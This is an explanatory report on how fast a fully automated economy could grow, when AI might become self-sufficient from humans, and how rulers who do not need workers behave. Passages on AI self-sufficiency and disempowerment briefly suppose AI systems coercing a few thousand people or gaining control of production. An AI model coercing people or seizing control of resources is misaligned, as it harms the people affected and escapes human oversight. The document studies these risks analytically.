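Fast growth would force miners to use poorer deposits. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment would take roughly another 800 million tonnes. Binder estimates that miners would then have to use ore containing 0.37 per cent copper, compared with about 0.5 per cent today, and would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne, rising to 3.3 times in an economy ten times the present size. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, copper no longer forms separate grains of ore, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Yet mining is such a small part of the economy that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings.

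Oil is a more serious problem, because people burn most of it. Binder estimates that about a third of the 1,572 billion barrels extracted so far went into building the existing capital stock. Doubling that capital stock would use 700 to 1,000 billion of the 1,500 billion recoverable barrels left. Growing it fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than remains. Gas would last longer and coal much longer, but burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate.

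Binder therefore modelled an economy that runs entirely on electricity. With plants working round the clock and power equipment at the prices expected for 2030, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four-hour batteries. The economy then doubles in about a year and a half. After a reader objected, Binder accepted that four hours of storage is not enough, so even 0.45 is too high for an economy that runs only on solar power. His lightweight solar design is meant to remove this disadvantage, but it depends on equipment that nobody has built.

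Construction delays also slow growth, and their effect is larger in a faster-growing economy. In the two-industry example, a half-year delay before each new machine starts work would raise the doubling time from 1.1 to 1.4 years, and a two-year delay would raise it to 2.1 years. For the American economy, Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. A six-month average corresponds to about a year of construction, since builders add materials throughout the project.

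The next table adds his assumptions one at a time. The last row uses a standard economic model of saving, in which owners give up some growth to consume more now.

| Assumption added | Growth rate, plants run as now | Growth rate, round the clock | Doubling time, round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing at central costs | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
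| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Owners consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Binder means the third row to cover the costs of both replacing fossil fuels and using poorer ores. Its value of 0.70 is much higher than his separate calculation for solar power with batteries. If the economy started from 0.45 instead, and delays slowed it in the same proportion, it would double in about 1.8 years without consumption and in more than three years with it. That is still far faster than any large economy has grown, but noticeably slower than the yearly doubling in the headline.

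### Methods better suited to robots

The calculation so far keeps factories as they were in 2017, with car parks, canteens and payroll departments that robots would not need. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes these and then looks for production methods that would suit cheap robot labour. It also assumes that AI eliminates all permit delays and builds everything at the fastest speeds yet demonstrated. Removing offices, drivers' cabs and other provisions for human workers gives a growth rate of 0.88 a year, or a doubling time of about nine and a half months.

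Three further changes are less certain. AI managers might bring average plants closer to the best ones in their industry. Owners could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, as in Binder's solar design. Factories could also use more labour and less equipment, because robots and computing would cost only about 8 per cent as much as the workers they replaced. With all these changes, the rate rises to between 1.28 and 1.41, and the economy doubles in about six months.

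Old American factories offer some evidence that such methods work. Businesses have spent decades buying machines to save on wages, so a steel mill of 1947 had many more workers than a modern one but less equipment per ton of steel. With free labour, the 1947 economy's Von Neumann growth rate would have been more than twice today's. Binder compared 97 products with their older equivalents and used a computer program to choose the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Combined with most of the other changes, this gives rates of up to 1.84 a year. His central range is 1 to 2, which means doubling every four to eight months.

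These numbers are less reliable than the ones from the 2017 tables. Claude estimated how much lighter each kind of equipment could be, and Binder says those estimates aren't based on measurements. Steel from 1947 may also be unsuitable for some modern uses. Binder trusts the comparison less for machinery, where he had to rely on inflation-adjusted sales.

Delays also limit the gains from better methods. In the two-industry example with a two-year wait, halving the number of machines each industry needs would raise the growth rate by only 47 per cent, because the wait would stay the same.

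One reader of the series estimated that a machine shop could copy itself in about five weeks if everything in it were a fifth of the normal size, because most industrial processes run faster when the equipment is smaller. The small shop would later have to build full-sized machines. The reader noted that ovens and electric motors do not speed up this way, and a machine shop is only one part of the supply chain.

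### Getting there from today's economy

The Von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Suppose that in the two-industry example 150 of the 160 machines supply energy and only 10 make machines. Households use 48 of the 50 units of energy produced. The economy adds 10 machines a year, so it starts out growing at 6 per cent.

If households keep using 48 units and all the new machines go where they are most useful, energy output takes 5.2 years to double, then 1.7 years to double again and 1.3 years to double a third time. The small group of machines that builds other machines grows at 62.5 per cent from the start, but it takes years to become a large part of the whole.

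The American economy is in a similar position, with many shops and offices but few machine-tool makers. Binder modelled the change using 71 industries, without letting consumption fall below today's level. He treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size, because everything else needs energy. The table gives the years from the start of full automation.

| Assumptions | Energy output doubles | Quadruples | Grows eightfold |
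|---|---|---|---|
| Plants run as now, no delays | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Plants run round the clock, no delays | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Round the clock, half-year delays, half of output invested | 4.3 | 6.6 | – |

In the most plausible cases, the first doubling takes four to five years and the second about half that. With one-year delays and only 30 per cent of output invested, the first doubling takes just under seven years. Investing more than about 70 per cent hardly helps, because the machine and construction industries cannot absorb the extra investment. Tearing down offices and shops for their materials saves a few months at most.

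Machinery and metal production double within months, because the United States makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would require. Power generation takes the longest to double. The country has about 1,300 gigawatts of generating capacity, so doubling it in four years would mean adding an average of 325 gigawatts a year, about six times what it added in 2025. China added more than 325 gigawatts in 2025 with human workers, although its economy was far better prepared to do so.

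The boom might not feel like abundance at first. Binder expects investors to bid up the prices of machinery and construction, and idle factories to reopen. More people might take factory jobs for a while. His model has tens of millions of robots after about four years, which is roughly consistent with Denain and Rivière's estimates of how many humanoids the world could make.

The model assumes a single planner who makes all the decisions and never builds the wrong factory. Real investors would have to guess which machines would be scarce in three years, and some would guess badly. The model also starts with AI and robots that can already do every job, so the four years do not include the time needed to develop them or to persuade firms to use them. However, much of the economy may have shifted towards robots and data centres before full automation, which would shorten the first doubling.

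### Dollars instead of tons

The tables record dollars, although growth depends on physical quantities such as tons of steel, but this matters less than it seems to. In the two-industry example, if the price of energy tripled, the energy in each machine would cost three times as much, but it would take only a third as many machines to produce a dollar's worth of energy. These changes cancel out, so the growth rate stays at 62.5 per cent.

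The cancellation works only if each row of the table describes one product. But a row combines many products, and some are much harder to make than others that sell for the same price. Binder's calculation uses 398 industries, but its equipment figures come from a coarser set of about 70. It therefore assigns a chip factory the same amount of equipment per dollar of sales as the rest of the electronics industry, including thermostat makers.

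### The argument about chips

A commenter on the first part of the series suggested that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, and that doubling their production every year could be difficult with current technology. The commenter still expected fast growth overall but thought the problem deserved study. Binder (djbinder) replied that his calculation concerns an economy already arranged for rapid growth. He said chips make up only a small part of its equipment, and building more chip factories in advance could offset a longer wait for new ones. He conceded that he might be missing a bottleneck because chips were "hidden within a larger sector".

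The commenter doubted that money could overcome long delays in such a complicated industry, and suggested that chips might start to limit growth at the fourth doubling if not at the first. Another reader asked whether the difficulty applied only to the most advanced chips. Chips with larger features do not need ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so manufacturers could probably expand production of them more easily, although these chips use more electricity for the same computing.

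Recent growth in AI computing capacity partly supports Binder. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American capacity more than tripled each year in 2024 and 2025, while spending on it grew by over 140 per cent a year. But much of this growth came from better chip designs and from taking a larger share of existing factories, since ASML still makes few of the machines that new factories need. The industry can triple its output of AI chips for a while without tripling its factories, partly by redirecting production from phones, but a whole economy cannot grow 16-fold by redirecting existing production.

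How soon chips would run short also depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the AI chips already sold could do the work of about 130 million people, not far short of the American workforce. The first doubling would then need few additional chips, and the commenter's guess that a shortage would come later looks reasonable. If matching a brain takes a hundred times as much computing, the existing chips could replace only 1.3 million workers, and chip supply would limit growth from the start. Binder agrees that computing costs 1,000 times higher than he assumes could slow growth considerably, but he expects them to fall quickly.

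A fairer test would give chip factories and their suppliers separate rows in the table, with their own equipment and delays. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* does part of this by allowing 90 days to process an advanced wafer, plus time to get a new factory working properly. It then assumes AI would make both about three times as fast. It does not model a component that only one company knows how to make, a constraint that more equipment alone would not remove.

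### One organisation and its suppliers

Input-output tables describe a whole country. Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy that would make everything it now imports, including the most advanced chips. An AI-run organisation would own only a few of the 400 industries and would have to buy whatever else it needed.

Trade need not slow growth. Suppose an organisation in the two-industry economy owns 100 machines that make machines and buys its energy. At the price that gives both industries the same return, a unit of energy costs 1.875 machines. The organisation makes 100 machines a year, trades 37.5 for energy and keeps 62.5, so it grows as fast as the whole economy. If the energy supplier doubles its price, the organisation keeps only 25 machines a year and its doubling time rises from 1.1 to 2.8 years, and if the supplier refuses to sell, the organisation stops growing.

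A single organisation's growth rate depends on bargaining as well as engineering. An organisation that bought from many competing suppliers would be fairly safe from any one supplier's demands, but one that relied on a single company for lithography machines would have to accept that company's terms or spend years learning to make the machines itself. Suppliers also have to expand at the same pace, and those that doubted the organisation would grow so fast might not build the power stations in time.

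### What economists dispute

Economists have mostly debated explosive growth in general rather than Binder's tables. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises earlier forecasts by Davidson and others for relying on a model in which output rises in proportion to capital, however much capital there is. Binder makes the same assumption for each industry, then corrects for depletion and delays. The assumption seems reasonable for steelworks, since a second identical plant with the same supplies should make as much steel as the first, but it is less reasonable where growth uses up good sites or depends on a few experts.

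In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey attributes the disagreement largely to "weak links", the essential tasks that hold back everything else. He cites the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who estimate that AI will raise output by 4 per cent by 2040 and that explosive growth may not become detectable until after 2100. Their model starts from the past pace of automation, whereas Binder's starts after automation is complete, so both could be right.

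Binder argues that to forecast slow growth is to forecast that full automation will not happen, which he calls a claim about technology and not about economics. That is only partly fair, because wages, interest rates and the cost of equipment all affect which jobs firms automate. But whether full automation will happen is what the two sides disagree about most. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 economic indicators and has so far found no decisive evidence of a takeoff. Both sides would expect that while people still do most of the work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that automation has historically taken over about 2 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, people would still be doing half of those tasks 34 years from now.

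## Expert forecasts of when AI could do without people

Binder's growth rates apply only once machines can do every job, and people who follow AI closely disagree by decades about when that will be. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee gave forecasts for when there would be a self-sufficient AI population, one that could keep copying itself if every human died. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI.

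Cotra thinks it is more likely than not that AI could do without people within ten years, and in her original post she thought it might happen within five. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. They disagree less about software. Lee would not be surprised if AI systems had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he doubts they would have enough good robot bodies to put those abilities to use.

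### Brains or bodies

Cotra thinks humanoid robots do little useful work mostly because of their software, which was also the main obstacle for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful. Lee thinks their bodies fall short too, especially their hands. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, he says, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force.

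Remote control offers a rough test of whether software or hardware limits robots, because a person takes the place of the software. In 2024 researchers at Stanford University built Mobile ALOHA, a wheeled robot with two simple grippers, and a person moving its arms could use it to cook and do laundry. No robot could do such a range of chores by itself at the time, which supports Cotra. Epoch AI reports that robots now navigate well enough to deliver food in several cities, but that robots for most industrial and household tasks are not yet in commercial use. This difference fits either explanation, since handling objects demands more than navigation does of both software and hardware.

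### From one good robot to millions

Lee's pessimism comes largely from reporting on simpler robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that travel at four miles an hour, were bringing people lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profit margins held them back. He also recalls that the self-driving car company Waymo could handle 99 per cent of cases ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

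Brooks agrees that serving a whole market is far harder than pleasing the first few dozen customers. A Waymo car once left him somewhere other than his house, even after he had spent more than 20 minutes with customer support.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from the first robot with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones in use. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if production were doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off, but he thinks repair is a separate problem, because a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a broken elbow motor would not be worth buying.

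In Cotra's example, robot production starts at 1,000 and doubles every year, so it would reach about a million a year after ten years and 100 million a year after nearly 17. At that pace, Lee's estimate is not especially slow. Cotra's own date requires either faster growth or an AI population that can get by with millions of robots instead of hundreds of millions. Humanoid makers have grown faster than that so far, but from a tiny base.

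### What chip workers know

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, meaning skills and facts they use but have never written down, such as the settings that stop one machine from developing a fault. An AI population that inherited the factories might face the same difficulty.

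Cotra expects companies to have trained AI systems on this work by then, because automating it would be profitable. She also thinks later systems will learn so quickly that they could pick up an unfamiliar job by reading the textbooks, doing it badly at first and improving through trial and error.

Lee doubts the profit would be large, since factories have probably automated most routine tasks already and might not run much faster without people. Cotra and the interviewer, Clara Collier, reply that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and trained staff are hard to find for new sites outside Taiwan. Lee accepts this, but suspects the bottleneck for new factories may be expertise that nobody has written down.

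TSMC's first factory in Arizona suggests that tacit knowledge can move to a new place within a few years, at least when the people who have it come along to teach it. In 2023 the company postponed production there by a year, citing a shortage of skilled workers, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. By late 2024 the factory's trial production reportedly yielded a slightly higher share of working chips than similar plants in Taiwan. AI systems could learn from the same people, but only while those people were still around. Learning by trial and error instead would be slow, because an advanced wafer takes about 90 days to process, and even with tests along the way, a mistake at an early step might go unnoticed for weeks.

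### How many people an AI-run industry would need

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. She wants someone to map the whole supply chain and track that number as it falls, because whether AI systems need a million people or a thousand matters a great deal for safety. If they needed only a few thousand, they might be able to coerce that many or find enough willing helpers. She finds it plausible that a sizeable AI civilisation could run on millions of bodies, only thousands of them human.

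Lee guesses that tens of millions of people would still be needed, though he is unsure and at one point allows for hundreds of millions. He argues that the remaining jobs would be spread across the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1 per cent of its work that robots cannot do, that person has to be in Chile. Other people would have to climb telephone poles or crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables.

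The number of sites can matter more than the amount of work in determining how many people are needed. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about 4.4 full-time workers, so 10,000 sites would need 44,000 people even if each site rarely needed help. A thousand people could cover only about 230 sites. Travelling crews could cover more, but only where a fault can wait for them to arrive.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these odd jobs. She compares them to language models, which learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time, after programmers had spent decades automating narrower tasks one by one. Lee expects specialised machines to stay cheaper for most work. A firm might use self-driving lorries but hire people to unload them, and it would then need more unloaders as it added lorries. Automation could therefore advance a long way while people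 were still needed.

The two also discussed a weaker milestone, AI managers directing human workers throughout society. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything cheaply, although he hopes people would refuse to live that way. He doubts a thousand workers would be enough, arguing that an industry needing so few human bodies could use bad robots instead and keep replacing them.

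The table shows how many replacements that would take, assuming that one robot fills each job and that nobody repairs it.

| Jobs to fill | Robots a year if each lasts a week | If each lasts a year | If each lasts five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1 million | 52 million | 1 million | 200,000 |
| 10 million | 520 million | 10 million | 2 million |

Makers were on course to ship about 60,000 humanoids in 2026. If those robots had the skill, that would be enough to keep a thousand jobs filled even if each robot lasted only a week. Filling ten million jobs with robots that last a year would take ten million robots a year, the highest annual output that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the end of 2030. Durability is therefore a serious obstacle only if Lee is also right that there are many jobs to fill.

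### A route without large robots

Cotra thinks AI systems might become self-sufficient without millions of humanoid robots. Superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves.

Lee thinks the human body may be as hard to imitate as a bird. Aircraft outperform birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build one that uses as little energy and can land on a branch. Steel and plastic may likewise never match a human hand, which heals when cut. Cotra sees this as a reason to think AI might skip ordinary robots and turn to biology. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it could take decades to develop.

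Hardly any evidence bears on this disagreement. Nobody knows how long it would take to design tiny self-copying machines that could maintain a data centre. That would depend largely on how far greater intelligence can reduce the number of slow experiments needed.

### What would change their minds

Over the next two or three years, Cotra would watch how quickly robot hands improve and how many humanoids companies make. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would expect self-sufficiency by this route to take longer. She would also watch whether robots of any kind take over more of the work at TSMC and in power plants.

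Lee pays more attention to humanoids in particular, including their price and how easy they are to repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies still made few humanoids, he would conclude that people remained essential. If the number of humanoids rose rapidly, he would suspect he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

The rapid rise in humanoid shipments is weak evidence against Lee, because few of the robots go to factories or warehouses. The number of hours of paid work a humanoid does between repairs would be a better test, but makers seldom publish it.

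### From self-sufficiency to supremacy

Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, defines further milestones by what would happen to an industry if all its human workers left. Farming would stop if its workers left today, because tractors and harvesters need people to run them. An industry reaches "adequacy" when its machines could produce at least some output without people. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI systems would do more damage than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner adds nothing to a good chess program.

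An industry can pass parity and still depend heavily on people, for example if it would lose 60 per cent of its output without people and 70 per cent without AI.

Cotra applies these milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, chip factories, their equipment suppliers and power plants. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would need far less data to learn physical skills. Production would then reach the same milestones as companies installed the AI and built enough robots for it to operate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said AI would probably surpass the best human experts at computer-based work in the early 2030s. It could then use human labour to build robots, and might be able to run its own supply chain within a year or two.

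AI production supremacy goes well beyond bare self-sufficiency. Cotra argues that it would require AI to have such varied skills that people would be "worse than useless" at any physical goal with a clear result, such as mining ore or launching a spacecraft. She expects that every country would by then depend on fully automated armed forces. Her definition does not quite guarantee that AI would have such broad skills. Output might rise when people left simply because accommodating them cost more than they contributed, even if they were still better at a few tasks.

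### Forecasts from larger groups

Epoch AI released ten forecasting questions with Denain and Rivière's report in April 2026. They appear on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. The table gives the estimates for seven of the questions on 15 October 2026.

| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When will commercially available robots be able to build IKEA furniture on their own? | November 2029 | 32 |
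| When will they be able to build a personal computer on their own? | February 2030 | 23 |
| When will general-purpose robots be able to build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 60% | 21 |
| How many robotics companies will reach a value of over $100 billion before 2032? | 5.26 | 15 |
| What share of precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67.3% | 11 |
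| Will Russia or Ukraine deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in one year before 2031? | 25% | 40 |

These groups are very small, so a few newcomers can move an estimate. In June, Metaculus' question *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* had 19 forecasters and an estimate of August 2030. By October, four more forecasters had joined and the estimate was six months earlier. A robot that could build a house by 2032 would weaken Lee's case about dexterity, but one success would not show that such robots were cheap or durable. None of the ten questions is about durability or the cost of repairs.

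Older questions have drawn more forecasters. In July 2026, 112 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 74 per cent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030, up from 45 per cent in October 2025. On another Metaculus question, 53 forecasters in October 2025 gave a median date of August 2032 for a reliable, general household robot, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038.

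Other experts expect slower progress, even on non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of a panel that began in 2025 with 339 scientists, economists, policy experts and people from the AI industry. The Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The experts' median date was 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. Cotra thus expects AI to do without people about 14 years before the median expert expects AGI. The Institute asks about robotics in a separate survey, so the 2050 date does not cover physical work.

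### Forecasting without a past case

No AI population has been self-sufficient, so forecasters have no track record of predicting such an event and must choose a comparison from history. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect slow change usually point to the past 100 to 150 years, when frontier economies grew by about 2 per cent a year and even electricity and computers did not raise the rate. People who expect fast change look back 10,000 years, to when growth was perhaps a twentieth of that, and argue that it could speed up again. Those who expect slow change think enthusiasts always overlook bottlenecks, while those who expect fast change think sceptics assume, without showing why, that bottlenecks will hold growth near its present rate.

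Wording can change a forecast as much as evidence does. At a conference in New York, Cotra saw seven or eight of about ten panellists predict that AI able to do everything humans can (AGI) would probably exist by 2030. Eight then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she questioned some of them, they fell back on a weaker definition of AGI. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a median of 2047. Those asked the same about every occupation gave a median of 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks.

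Cotra chose self-sufficiency partly because its definition is harder to weaken. Her forecast of "more likely than not" by 2036 leaves a substantial chance of being wrong, so the outcome will be weak evidence about her judgement. A self-sufficient AI population by then would count more heavily against Lee, who considers it very unlikely.

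## Comparative evidence on rulers who do not depend on workers or taxpayers

If machines could do all the work, people would lose bargaining power as well as wages. Governments grant rights and public services partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and employers raise pay because they need staff. Workers can strike, taxpayers can resist, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If automated industry could supply a government with goods, revenue and weapons, these people would have little to withhold. This could happen well before AI met Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency, because a ruler who relied on only a few thousand technicians could pay them well and ignore everyone else.

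### Petrostates, the intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

Binder writes that taxes and military service have given citizens leverage over their governments, while rulers who live off oil wells can already ignore their people. Full automation "could make every state a petrostate". He does not consider this inevitable, since the same machines could build houses and hospitals. He thinks everyone could live like a wealthy American within about a decade of full automation.

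*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends the argument to companies and focuses on investment in people. A government that taxes wages gains from good schools, because educated workers earn more. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, schools would cost money without bringing in revenue. Parents might still want human teachers, but powerful people would have no economic reason to pay for them.

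Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country (a group of mostly rich states) in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. The indicator measures dependence on one source of money, which need not harm citizens, as Norway's example shows.

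Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry that even owners and rulers might lose control. People influence society deliberately, by voting or boycotting, and also without trying, because institutions depend on human work and spending. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American output and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so most firms have to serve people to survive. Even if no AI system plotted to take control, competition would push firms and governments to hand more and more decisions to AI, and those that refused would fall behind.

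People might grow richer during this process, through shares or public payments, while AI systems directed a growing part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run industry outbids people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities.

Limits on what rulers may do would help against the danger that Binder, Drago and Laine describe. They would help much less if competition were driving the change, since even a well-meaning government would have to keep up with its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

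*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios in which people lose power while AI advances, pointing out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People who still had some power could use it to interrupt that progress, as Texas did when it paused approvals of data centres.

### Does being needed bring rights?

In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied inheritance taxes in 19 countries from 1816 to 2000. Top rates rose sharply in countries that raised a mass army for war, compared with countries that did not, while giving more people the vote had little effect. Scheve and Stasavage argue that once a government had conscripted ordinary men, people demanded that the rich make a sacrifice too.

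The study supports the idea that governments make concessions to people they need, and suggests that votes alone may not lead them to tax wealth heavily. Britain and the United States kept their top tax rates high for about three decades after 1945, so concessions can outlast the need that produced them. But mass armies do not reliably bring rights. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany both raised enormous armies and gave their soldiers very little say in government.

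Workers can also be essential and still have few rights. Foreigners make up nearly 90% of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, but they cannot vote, and the government can deport them for striking. Being needed helps people only if they can refuse to cooperate. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians seldom dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. That is encouraging for a future without jobs, although today's pensioners also have the support of working relatives who expect to need pensions themselves.

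### Does oil harm democracy?

Rentier states, which live mainly on oil or another resource, are the closest thing to a real test of the argument. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, scored 113 states from 0 to 10 for democracy over the years 1971 to 1997. He tested whether a state's fuel exports helped to predict its score five years later, after allowing for its income, its earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and whether it was a rich Western state.

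Fuel exports worth 45 per cent of national output, about the level in Kuwait or Nigeria, lowered the score by about 1.5 points. Other mineral exports worth the same share lowered it by 2.1 points. Exports of food and other farm products did not lower it, which fits the argument, because farming employs many people and sends little money directly to the government.

The effect was much larger in poor countries. The table gives Ross's predictions for a country of 20 million people that had no oil and then began to export $10 billion of it a year. The figures allow for the benefit that higher incomes bring to democracy.

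| Yearly income per person before the discovery | Change in democracy score after five years |
|---|---|
| $800 | –0.93 |
| $1,720 | –0.54 |
| $8,000 | –0.16 |

Ross found tentative support for three explanations. Oil money lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, pays for police and soldiers, and makes a country richer without creating the educated, specialised workforce that can organise and bargain. The last explanation may apply best to AI, since automation could remove specialised jobs that people already have.

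A comparison between countries can mislead if oil states differ from others in ways the researcher has not measured. When Ross compared each country only with its own past, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, but most of the other influences he tested were not significant either.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2007), a draft of an article published in 2011, Haber and Menaldo mainly objected that the usual method of testing whether oil harms democracy treats Venezuela as if it could have become Denmark without oil. Colombia is a better comparison, because the two countries were one state until 1830 and were both poor and authoritarian when Venezuela struck oil in 1917. In the 2011 article, Haber and Menaldo used data from 1800 to 2006 and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to harm democracy. Of 53 states that relied on such resources, they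 thought that at most eight had suffered politically.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the effect began only around 1980. Before the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and at five times the rate of countries with oil income above $500 per person. Andersen and Ross also objected that Haber and Menaldo had judged the 53 states without a comparison group. Those states became slightly more democratic, but countries without oil made much more progress.

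The timing suggests that oil harms democracy when the government receives the profits. If private companies kept most of the income from AI, governments would still need to tax people, and the comparison with petrostates would fit the companies better than the governments.

Later reviews mostly support Ross. Ross (2015) reviewed the field after hundreds of studies had appeared and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of existing studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy worldwide, though it varied considerably between regions and with countries' institutions.

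Latin America is an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Dunning argues that in very unequal countries, the rich resist democracy less when oil revenue can pay for public spending instead of taxes on them. AI would have the same effect only if the public owned the machines. Private owners would have more reason to fear democracy, because voters would want to tax them.

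### Why Norway and the Gulf monarchies differ

When Norway found oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years, with capable officials, working courts and a critical press. Drago and Laine report that its public fund, which invests the oil income, is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. In the Gulf, ruling families already held power when the oil money arrived, and they used the money to keep it. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, describe a school of thought in which resource wealth stabilises whatever kind of government a country already has, which accounts for both outcomes.

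Some autocrats share much more of their country's wealth than others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion in the south until the mid-1970s.

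Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would still lead rulers to grant benefits once they had advanced AI. Better surveillance and armed drones could remove the threat, and rulers could then withdraw the benefits they had granted.

### Influence without force

An AI-run producer could become powerful without breaking any law. In October 1903, the Amalgamated Copper Company, which later became Anaconda, closed nearly all its mines and smelters in Montana, putting about 15,000 people out of work just before winter. It had been losing lawsuits to a rival with friends among the local judges, and it wanted a law that would let it reject a judge as biased. The governor agreed to call a special session of the legislature, the company reopened, and the law passed in December. Michael Malone describes these events in *The Battle for Butte* (1981).

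The company also came to own most of Montana's daily newspapers, which it kept until 1959. Its president, John D. Ryan, ran the state's main electricity company too. Even so, the company did not always get its way. In 1924 Montanans voted for a higher tax on mines, although they also voted out the governor who had campaigned for it.

An AI-run producer without human staff could not threaten to lay people off. It would have influence as an employer mainly early on, while AI managers still directed human workers, and those workers could strike, as Butte's miners often did. Later, its influence might come more from its customers and suppliers. If most of a country's factories relied on its robots or steel, their owners would oppose any regulation that might interrupt deliveries, and the producer could supply its political allies first.

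Governments can become protective of companies that pay them a lot of tax. In 2023 ten companies paid about half of Ireland's corporation tax, or roughly a seventh of all its tax revenue. Ireland is a healthy democracy, and its voters have done well out of these companies. But when the European Commission ruled in 2016 that Apple owed Ireland €13 billion, or thousands of euros per household, the Irish government joined Apple in fighting the decision until they lost in 2024.

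Companies also lobby and pay for election campaigns. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with over $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect a feedback loop in which firms use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion, then grow richer under the resulting policies.

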